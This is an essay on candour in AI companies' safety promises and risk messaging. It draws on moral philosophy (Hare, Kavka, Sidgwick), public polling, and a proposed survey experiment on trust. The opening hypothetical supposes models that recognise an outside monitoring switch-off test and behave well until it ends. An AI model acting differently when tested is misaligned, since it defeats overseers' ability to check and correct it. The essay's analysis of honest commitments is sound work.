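The invented company in the last section promised not to release any model that switched off its monitoring in a test by two outside laboratories. The promise ran until February 2030. The company could change it only with 180 days' notice, and never while a model was failing the test.

Suppose that by September 2027 its models have learned to recognise the test and behave well until it is over. The company might write:

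> We are withdrawing our promise to run the switch-off test until February 2030, and will stop running it on 1 March 2028. Forty-one of our staff told us that the promise was one of their reasons for joining, and two customers mention it in their contracts. We have written to all of them. Our latest model can tell when the laboratories are testing it, so a pass no longer means much. We knew in 2027 that this could happen, and we should have promised the test for one year, not three. No model is failing the test today. Until 1 March the old promise applies in full. After that, we will still not release any model that outside testers have seen switch off our monitoring, and the $150 million stays with the trustee until February 2030 to back that rule. By 1 December both laboratories will write reports, which we can't edit, on whether our reason is true and whether the public will be less safe.

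Some readers will still conclude that the company's promises last only as long as they are convenient. The company can answer them only by keeping its remaining rule, especially when that is expensive. The notice does give them the date, the reason and a deadline for two outside laboratories to report on whether that reason is true.

If the real reason were a rival's new model, the second paragraph would have to read: "A competitor will release a similar model in April without this test, and we are not willing to fall behind." That would be much harder to publish, and a board that would not approve it should consider keeping the promise.

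## Speaking in rules while reasoning about outcomes

People tend to trust speakers who follow rules, so a leader who bases every decision on outcomes has a reason to talk as if she follows them too. Whether this deceives anyone depends on what she will do when a rule becomes inconvenient.

Suppose the heads of three AI companies, Ruth, Omar and Dale, each say, "We will not release a model that fails the escape test." Ruth would keep a failing model locked up even if she became convinced that releasing it would save lives. Omar thinks a company that follows this rule will do more good over the years than one that weighs each release, and he says so whenever he states the rule. Dale adds "never, whatever happens", but he has told his board that he would release a failing model if a rival was about to overtake them.

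Only Dale is deceiving people. Ruth's listeners expect her to keep the rule, and she will. Omar's listeners know what he plans to do and why. Dale has deliberately led his listeners to believe something about his future conduct that he knows is false. His statement is dishonest even if he never faces the choice, and even if his exception is wise.

The experiments on predictability are somewhat encouraging for Omar, since people know what to expect from him when he states a rule openly. But nobody has tested how audiences respond to an AI company that explains its rules as he does. The philosophers who have written most about people like him asked whether such a position is coherent and right, not whether it wins trust.

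### Hare's two levels of moral thinking

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought that someone could judge by outcomes and still be deeply attached to rules. He distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the "critical" level, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes it, a person chooses principles by giving equal weight to the preferences of everyone the principles would affect. At the "intuitive" level, where people spend most of their lives, they follow simple principles they learned as children.

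Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), gives Hare's reason for the second level. People who try to calculate the effects of each action in daily life will usually get the answer wrong, particularly through bias in their own favour. Critical thinking therefore leads to the conclusion that they mostly shouldn't calculate. Hare thought they should break their principles only with the "greatest repugnance", rather than treat them as rules of thumb to drop whenever an exception looks attractive.

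Omar could use this argument almost unchanged. When a rival launches a better model, he will have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to decide that his own failing model is safe enough. He therefore chose the rule in advance, while he was calm, and doesn't intend to recalculate under that pressure. George Berkeley argued similarly in 1712 that people should choose rules for the good of mankind, but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003).

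Williams doubts that anyone can live this way. Truthfulness and loyalty produce the results Hare wants only if people value them for their own sake. Someone who sees loyalty as a way to produce good results, and remembers this under pressure, will ask whether being loyal will produce them this time. Williams thinks such a person would need "some kind of willed forgetting" to stay loyal. Omar can't easily forget, because his job is to weigh outcomes and his board will ask him to do it.

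Williams probably overstates the difficulty. A doctor can know that confidentiality exists because it benefits patients and still be appalled at the thought of breaking it. But she learned the rule over many years, among colleagues who would also be appalled, and an AI company may have written its rule only recently.

Omar's listeners can therefore believe everything he says and still doubt that he will keep the rule. He may expect to keep it but trust his own calculations instead when a rival's launch is in the news. He may also decide on another calm day that a different rule would do more good. He can reduce the first doubt by letting outsiders run the test and the second by promising several months' notice of any change.

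### Why a pure maximiser may be unable to promise sincerely

Dale might wish he were more like Ruth, because people would then have good reason to trust him. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) shows why he may not be able to become like her just by deciding to.

A billionaire offers you a million dollars to intend to drink a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you intend at midnight tonight to drink it tomorrow afternoon, he will pay you tomorrow morning. A perfect brain scanner will check your intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you are free to change your mind after he pays you.

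Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But once the money is in your account, drinking the toxin will gain you nothing and make you ill. You know tonight that you will see it this way tomorrow, so you expect not to drink it, and someone who expects not to drink it doesn't intend to. The contract rules out the obvious solutions, such as hypnosis or signing away your savings if you fail to drink. Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they like, just as they can't believe whatever they like, because "our intentions are constrained by our reasons for action."

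An unselfish AI company can face the same problem. Suppose a sincere promise to pause in 2028 would do 100 units of good this year, because rivals would copy it, and actually pausing would do 40 units of harm. Promising and pausing would do 60 units more good than not promising. But by 2028 the good will already have been done and only the harm will lie ahead, so a leader who looks only at future outcomes will want to break the promise, as with the flood plain. Kavka's argument suggests that if she foresees this, she may be unable to promise sincerely.

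According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely, though not universally, agree that an ordinary rational person couldn't form the intention to drink the toxin simply by deciding to. But David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have argued, roughly, that it can be rational to carry out a plan that was worth adopting as a whole. Mele (1996) criticises both in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*.

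Kavka allows that someone who takes pride in never releasing himself from a promise to himself could win the million. Ruth is like this. She has a reason to drink the toxin tomorrow because she said she would, so she can intend tonight to drink it.

The puzzle is less severe for a real company because it has a reason to keep this promise: it will want people to believe the next one. That reason is weakest when the stakes are highest, for example if the company's leaders think the next model will decide who controls the technology. The real case is also worse in one way. The billionaire has a brain scanner and pays nothing for a false intention, but the public has only the company's word, so Dale can collect the goodwill without forming the intention.

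An honest maximiser can give herself a new reason to keep the promise, such as a large deposit she would lose by breaking it. Otherwise she can announce only what she intends: "We expect to pause, but we would carry on if we thought pausing would make things worse."

### Keeping the exception secret

Dale might defend himself by saying that the public is better off hearing "never", because an exception would encourage less careful companies to invent their own. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, took this kind of argument seriously in *The Methods of Ethics*. In passages collected in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, he considers a person who has found a justified exception to an ordinary moral rule. A community of enlightened utilitarians could use the exception wisely, but telling everyone else might weaken their respect for the rule and do more harm than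 good. It may then be right to do secretly, or recommend to a friend, what it would be wrong to advocate in public. Sidgwick published this opinion even though he saw that, by the same reasoning, it should "itself be kept comparatively secret".

Williams calls this "Government House utilitarianism", because it reminds him of colonial officials who understand the real reasons for the rules while the people they govern simply obey. An AI company is in a similar position if its leaders discuss exceptions to its rules among themselves but tell the public there aren't any.

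Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). In an example from the Polish translation, *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), a deserter with two small children faces life in prison. His general quietly gives him duties behind the lines and has the records destroyed. The army would fight less well if soldiers learned that fathers could desert safely, but nobody finds out, and the children keep their father.

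De Lazari-Radek and Singer's hardest case is a surgeon who could kill a patient during a brain operation without anyone suspecting her, and use his organs to save four others. They accept that killing him would be right if she could be certain it would stay secret. They add that nobody should recommend it, and that in the real world it is probably best to tell doctors, even in private, never to consider such a thing.

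Brad Hooker, a rule-consequentialist, judges an act by whether it follows the rules that would have the best effects if people generally accepted them. In *Publicity in morality* (2010), he defends the requirement that moral rules be suitable for everyone to know, teach and use to justify themselves to others. He had earlier called Sidgwick's proposal "paternalistic duplicity" and said it would be wrong even if it did the most good.

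De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that Hooker can't exclude secrecy altogether, because he lets people break a rule to prevent a disaster. They imagine an army whose soldiers can follow only one simple rule, to hold their positions unless ordered to retreat. One unusually clever soldier correctly sees that resistance is hopeless and escapes. A television crew asks him why he left. He has to lie to prevent a disaster, because if he tells the truth, other soldiers will run away whenever they feel frightened and the country will lose the war.

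This exchange is especially relevant to AI companies because their leaders think a disaster is possible in almost every important decision. A company that would break any rule to prevent a catastrophe might use that exception to justify releasing a model, withholding one, overtaking a rival or misleading a regulator. If a company has such an exception, the public needs to know, because it could matter more than all the rules together.

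Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, agrees with Sidgwick's defenders that the usual arguments fail to show that moral theories must be public. A moral theory can be true even if some people shouldn't believe it, but that doesn't give a company permission to mislead the people it puts at risk.

Even de Lazari-Radek and Singer think openness is right in most cases. They imagine colonial administrators debating how to govern people they never consult, and persuading themselves that whatever suits the empire is best for everyone. They add that most people don't want to be deceived by those in positions of trust, and that a utilitarian who counts preferences must count that one. Their defence of the surgeon depends on perfect secrecy. No AI company can expect that when its employees resign in public and its emails may end up in court, so Dale's secret is too risky even by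 Sidgwick's standards.

Defending secrecy also reduces trust, as Singer found. He had once argued that well-off people should give away everything they can spare, but in a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan he asked for about 10% of income. Caplan then read the 2010 paper and wrote in *Singer and the Noble Lie* that it was "all but certain" that Singer was feigning moderation for the greater good. One reader suggested that Singer had only changed his emphasis. The podcaster Joe Walker later asked Singer whether the 10% figure was an example of secret morality, and Singer defended promoting a simple standard. Caplan excerpts that interview in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*.

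Omar faces the same suspicion. He admits that he judges rules by their effects, so listeners can ask whether he judges honesty the same way, and whether he has an exception he thinks they are better off not knowing about. Another assurance from Omar won't settle this, but letting outsiders read his board papers might.

### Softening a belief to sound sensible

A speaker can also mislead people by sounding less worried than she is. Axios reported that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. His former colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Fortune (2026) reported that Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

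Coxon didn't name any executives or describe what they had said. The journalist Taylor Lorenz, quoted in a second Fortune article (2026), complained that he offered no "actual proof and receipts" that would let anyone correct the problem. Marks's remark is evidence that senior people are afraid, but not that they hide it. Axios had talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly "spooked", which is better evidence of private fear. But some of that fear was already public. Amodei had given his 25% estimate, and OpenAI's leaders had warned days earlier that AI was entering a frightening phase. It is plausible that some executives hide their fear, but nobody has shown how many do.

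In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues for speaking plainly. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to say what they thought. The boldest of them suggested that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he had a much bigger worry, which was that AI might start improving itself within three years and wipe everyone out.

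Soares also thinks that people notice when a speaker is hiding something, and that this hurt SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports before the governor vetoed it. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. Listeners who are told that everyone might die and that the remedy is an annual report may reasonably suspect another motive. Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance talked about AI regulation as a gift to China or to the big technology companies, which Soares took as a sign that politicians hadn't understood what the bill was for.

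One of the bill's authors concluded the opposite, that a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares concedes that the events fit both views. His newer evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they asked for an endorsement, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and Soares was promoting the book at the time. His friend also pointed out that blunt language working in 2025 doesn't show it would have worked in 2023. The evidence suggests that some influential people will listen to a blunt warning, but it doesn't show that they will trust the speaker more.

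The best argument for adapting one's words is in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. The commenter, speaking for people who put the risk at about 25%, says he can't honestly tell people that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop", because some ways of stopping it would make things much worse. He compares this to Iranian leftists saying that the Shah's regime should end. They were right in a sense, but a great deal depended on what replaced it.

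Adapting is also practical, because a politician with ten minutes and a vote on incident reports needs to hear about incidents. Another commenter argues that a stronger SB 1047 would have been easier to attack and would have won no new supporters. Soares himself recalls thinking that his advice would make the bill less likely to pass but would improve the public conversation.

Speakers can choose which of their beliefs to start with, but they shouldn't leave listeners with a false impression of what they think or want. Another comment describes people who wish AI development would stop, but who worry about a harmful kind of stop and end up telling outsiders that stopping is naive. Their listeners never learn that they would stop if they could. The commenter who had mentioned the Shah agreed that he had sometimes made this mistake, and said he was trying to say more consistently that he wishes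 development would stop.

Soares thinks both campaigners and AI developers can speak with this kind of candour. One of his examples of a courageous statement is a developer saying that ideally every AI company would shut down, but that he is building AI anyway because he thinks he will do it better than the next person.

### Three tests of candour

A speaker can ask three questions before making a statement.

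1. Would listeners feel misled if they read my private reasoning? They may dislike the reasoning, but that is a different reaction. Omar's listeners might wish he didn't judge rules by their effects, but he told them that he does.

2. Would I correct a misreading that flatters me? Anthropic's critics say it failed to do this when people took its promise to pause as binding.

3. Is the exit clause as prominent as the promise? If the promise is in the headline, the exception belongs in the first paragraph, and in an interview it belongs in the same answer.

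People judge their own candour generously, so someone outside the organisation should read the private notes next to the public statement.

Suppose an invented AI company announces:

> We will never release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. On this, there is no trade-off.

The company's directors have privately agreed to release such a model if a rival has already released an equally dangerous one. They think holding back would then lose them customers without making anyone safer, and they put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at 40%. On page 31 of its safety policy, the company reserves the right to "respond to changes in the competitive landscape". A newspaper has called it "the one lab that won't", and the company's press office has shared the article.

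The statement fails all three tests. The directors may also be wrong about the danger, since two such models give criminals more chances than one, but outsiders can't argue with an exception they don't know about. A candid version would be:

> We will not release a model that outside testers find could help someone build a biological weapon, unless a rival has already released one that is just as dangerous. We think there is a 40% chance that a rival will do so by the end of 2028. We made this a rule because we don't trust ourselves to judge each case well with a launch at stake. If we decide to use the exception, we will announce it 30 days before the release.

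This is far less comforting, and many readers will find the exception unacceptable, but they can now object while the company still has time to remove it.

Now suppose an advocate tells a committee of legislators:

> We are only asking companies to report serious incidents. This is a modest transparency measure, and nobody wants to stop AI development.

She privately puts the risk of extinction at 30% and wants an international ban on building superintelligence. She supports incident reports for their own sake, but also hopes they will persuade people that a ban is necessary. She describes the bill accurately, but the committee would feel misled by her word "nobody", since she is one of the people who want to stop. If a senator thanked her for not being "one of the doom people", she would have to choose between correcting him and keeping his vote. The closest thing an advocate has to an exit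 clause is her next request, and saying "only" hides that request.

She could say instead:

> This bill requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days. It would be worth passing even if you think the larger dangers are exaggerated. I don't think they are. I put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 30%, and I also want an international ban on building superintelligence. You can support this bill even if you oppose that ban.

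She still adapts her words to her audience by beginning with the subject the committee has to vote on. The last part may lose her some votes. If she has only a minute to speak, she can leave out the ban, as long as she also leaves out "only" and "nobody" and answers honestly if anyone asks what she wants next.

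## Testing whether a message costs trust

An advocate who tells a committee that she puts the risk of extinction at 30% could win the vote on incident reports and still leave the senators thinking less of her. Nobody would know unless they asked the senators about her as well as the bill. People who discuss AI risk messages often treat four different outcomes as one:

- belief, or how likely a listener thinks the danger is
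- concern, or how much the listener worries about it compared with other problems
- policy support, or whether the listener wants a particular law
- trust in the speaker, or whether the listener would rely on this person's word and judgement

People can believe that AI threatens humanity without treating it as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June. About 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, so hardly anyone who held the belief made AI a priority.

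A message can also increase belief, worry and support for regulation while reducing trust in the speaker. Someone who hears the head of an AI company say there is a 10% chance of extinction may believe it, worry about it, want a law, and decide that the speaker is especially unfit to be in charge. The distrust may even be why they want the law. That result might satisfy a campaigner, but it should not satisfy a company that wants to keep making its own safety decisions.

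### What existing studies measured

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is the most direct study of a live audience. Nate Soares, the MIRI president who argues for speaking plainly about extinction, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, the audience estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

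About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer, and the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. Newcomers' answers changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

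The attendees had chosen to come to an evening about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and there was no control group. Some may have given higher answers the second time because they could tell what the speaker hoped for. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left unconvinced, the results would make the talk look more persuasive than it was. The study does show that a sympathetic audience can hear a blunt warning of extinction without a drop in belief or support. It can't show what the audience thought of Soares, because the survey had no question about him.

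In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested written warnings on people who hadn't sought them out. Most of their 815 American participants read neutral articles about AI that either made the systems sound human ("how they think") or didn't ("the mechanisms behind them"). A separate group of 97 read a "Doomsday" packet of published articles about catastrophic risks.

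The 97 participants came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change and no change, favoured a change by about 147,000 to 1 for the effect on society and 37 to 1 for safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to the extinction argument. It leaned against any change in how much participants blamed developers for harm, and no other question came closer to being about the companies.

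This part of the study also compared people only with their earlier selves. The questions about testing differed before and after, which may explain some of the change in people's answers.

In the main experiment, human-sounding language made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues suggest that readers may respond more to a text's content than to its style. If that holds for trust, a lab leader's choice between "10%" and "a serious risk" will matter less than the fact that the company is still building AI.

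Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should talk less about extinction. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. People can easily imagine losing a job or a chatbot harming a child. The researchers tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst.

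The result is useful to a campaigner choosing an opening for a general audience. But this method only ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still persuade people. Nobody in the test had to sign a petition or call a politician. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme, and a single line about an AI therapist sharply lowered the score for mental health. Almost a year after the test, Jacob Coxon's resignation post reached 150 million views, which shows that a warning about extinction can at least get attention.

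Trust could also change the advice. If a campaigner fears extinction most but talks only about jobs, listeners who later learn this may feel misled. A test of how compelling each message sounds when people first hear it can't detect that.

None of these studies compared how a probability, an expected value and a commitment affect trust in someone speaking about AI risk. Neither did the experiments on moral dilemmas, juries, promises or reversals. Hou and colleagues note that few controlled experiments have measured how language affects people's views of AI.

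### What the polls of autumn 2026 can and can't show

Polls published after the warnings of September 2026 found that most Americans were worried about AI and wanted rules for it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% of Americans were "very concerned" and 35% "somewhat concerned" that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slowed development. Asked what companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also reported that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people and wanted to slow its development, not stop it.

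The same public distrusted the people giving the warnings. Earlier polls are evidence against the idea that the extinction figures caused this distrust. *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports a poll of 2,257 likely voters by the advocacy group Demand Progress. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a CNBC survey of more than 1,000 adults aged 18 to 34.

| Poll | Date | Question | Result |
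|---|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress | 24–25 November 2025 | Trust or distrust AI companies "to adequately prioritize safety" | 70% distrust, 12% trust |
| CNBC, described by Wilkins | August 2026 | "Who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" | 69% don't trust Sam Altman, 70% Elon Musk, 71% Mark Zuckerberg |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 30 September 2026 | How much trust in the leaders of AI companies | 45% none at all, 29% not so much, 21% some, 3% a lot |

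The questions and samples differ too much to show whether trust rose or fell, but distrust was clearly widespread before Coxon resigned.

The CNBC survey doesn't show that extinction estimates cause distrust. *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (The News International, 2026) reports that more than three in four of the young adults didn't trust Dario Amodei, who had publicly given a 25% chance of disaster. More of them distrusted Amodei than Altman, but even more, 81%, distrusted Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir and isn't known for extinction estimates.

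Even a large fall in trust after September would have several possible causes. Quinnipiac's release mentions warnings about rogue AI agents. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes fights over data centres in the midterm elections, fears about jobs, and a president who opposed slowing down. All of this reached the public in the same few weeks as Evan Hubinger's estimate. Comparing people who did and didn't see his post wouldn't isolate its effect, because people who already distrusted AI companies may have been more likely to read and share it.

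Comparing results from different pollsters is even less reliable. In May, 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast in an Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Ortutay and Sanders report that 64% called its development "too fast" in a poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. Comparing the two figures directly would imply that the warnings made people less worried. Question wording also has a large effect. In October 2025, 53% of adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). That is about twice the share of voters who expected extinction in Jain's poll eight months later.

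Repeating a poll question avoids some of these problems. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm was 55% in March (Bloomberg Law, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026) and 53% in September. The September warnings didn't visibly change that answer, though the question was about AI rather than the people who talk about it.

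YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked the public on 13 November about "the leaders of major AI companies". Repeating the question in the same words could track these leaders' reputation. But people judge them on everything they have done, so the answers couldn't isolate the effect of one sentence about extinction.

### The missing experiment

Random assignment can isolate it. Researchers would show each participant one short statement by an invented speaker, who is a campaigner, a university researcher or the head of an AI company. Every speaker warns that AI could escape human control and asks for a law requiring outside safety tests. Only one sentence of the statement changes:

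- Number: "I think there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2036."
- Expected value: "If outside tests cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save about eight million lives on average."
- Commitment: "I will publish every outside test result I receive within 30 days, whatever it shows."

Three speakers and three wordings make nine groups. All three speakers can make this promise, but only the lab leader could promise to stop training a model. The expected-value sentence is an argument for precaution, so a lab leader using expected value to justify building would need a separate test.

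The researchers should add a fourth wording, a plain warning that "the danger is serious", if they have the resources. Without it, a difference in trust between the number and the commitment could mean either that the number lowered trust or that the commitment raised it.

Participants would then answer separate questions about the risk, its rank among their other worries, the proposed law and the speaker. Ratings of a speaker can exaggerate what people will do, as they did in the footbridge experiments. So the researchers should also ask participants an unrelated factual question, with a small cash prize for accuracy, and measure how far they shift their answers towards the speaker's.

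Three more questions would help explain the results. Before reading the statement, participants should say whether they think companies are right to build advanced AI, since much of their trust may come from agreeing with the speaker. Afterwards, they should say how easily they could predict the speaker's behaviour and what chance of extinction they think he would give. If readers of the commitment assume that he sees a 1% risk, they may trust him mainly because he sounds less extreme rather than because of his promise.

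If 45% of Americans have no trust at all in the heads of AI companies, many participants will give the lab leader the lowest possible score whatever he says. Giving the number could then appear to reduce trust in him less than in the campaigner, only because those scores can't go any lower. A scale from 0 to 100 would help, and so would reporting how many people chose the lowest score.

### How many people it needs

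A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small but worth finding. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, it is 0.3 points. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning that if the true difference is this large, they would detect it in four out of five such experiments. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each of two groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 393.

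The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Two wordings for one speaker therefore need 786 people.

The more interesting question is whether a number costs a lab leader more trust than it costs a campaigner. This is an interaction, or a difference between two differences. Suppose that switching from a commitment to a number lowers trust in the lab leader by 0.3 standard deviations and trust in the campaigner by 0.1. The interaction is 0.2. Estimating it takes four averages instead of two, each with its own random error, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4:

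n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 785.

The test would need 785 people in each of four groups, or 3,140 in total. Detecting an interaction half as large would take four times as many. All nine groups would take 7,065 people, and adding the plain warning would bring the total to 9,420.

With nine groups, researchers can make nine different two-by-two comparisons, and the more they make, the more likely they are to find a difference by chance. They should register one main comparison in advance. The best choice is to compare a lab leader with a campaigner, each giving either a number or a commitment.

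### Keeping or breaking the promise

A promise that wins trust at first could lose more trust later. So a month after the first stage, the researchers would tell a random half of the participants that the speaker had received an embarrassing test result and published it within 30 days, and tell the other half that the speaker had hidden it. They would do this for every wording, including those without a promise, because hiding a bad result would lose trust anyway. The effect of breaking the promise is how much more trust a speaker loses by hiding the result after promising to publish it than without having made that promise.

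If 70% of participants return, each combination of wording and conduct will have about 824 people across the three speakers, enough to detect an interaction of 0.2. Testing whether broken promises hurt lab leaders more than campaigners is harder because it requires comparing two such interactions. That comparison uses eight averages, each from only about 275 people, so the experiment would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.48 or larger.

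Suppose the average trust ratings on a seven-point scale came out like this:

| Wording | Published the result | Hid the result |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Commitment | 4.6 | 2.5 |

The promise gains 0.4 points if the speaker keeps it and loses 0.8 if the speaker breaks it. The two wordings earn equal trust on average when the chance of breaking it is one in three, because 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.8 × 1/3. A speaker who thinks the chance is higher would keep more trust by not promising. These ratings are invented, but the experiment would produce real ones.

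### What would count in favour of each style

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| The number costs every speaker trust, compared with the plain warning | Describing the danger in words first, and giving the number with its basis when someone asks |
| The number costs only the lab leader trust | Numbers for campaigners and researchers; a lab leader should explain the decision to build alongside the number |
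| The expected value raises support for the law without lowering trust | Showing the calculation in public as well as to officials |
| The commitment raises trust, and the speaker is unlikely to break it | Leading with a promise |
| No wording differs from another by more than 0.1 standard deviations | Whichever wording tells listeners most; the speaker's conduct probably matters more |

The last result needs careful interpretation, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there isn't one. With 2,355 people reading each wording, the margin of error on a comparison would be about 0.06 standard deviations, small enough to rule out a difference of 0.1 if the measured gap is close to zero. With 50 people per wording, the margin would be about 0.4.

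A wording also shouldn't count as better if it earns trust by giving people the wrong idea of what the speaker believes. If readers of the commitment think the speaker puts the risk at 1% when she puts it at 10%, she should add the number even if it makes them trust her somewhat less.

A campaign group that can't afford 7,000 participants can still test one choice, such as whether its spokeswoman should open with a number or a promise. The test needs 786 people, randomly assigned to the two versions, and a separate question about whether they trust her. With only 100 people, 50 per version, the test will reliably detect only a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations or more, so the group shouldn't change what she says because of a smaller difference.
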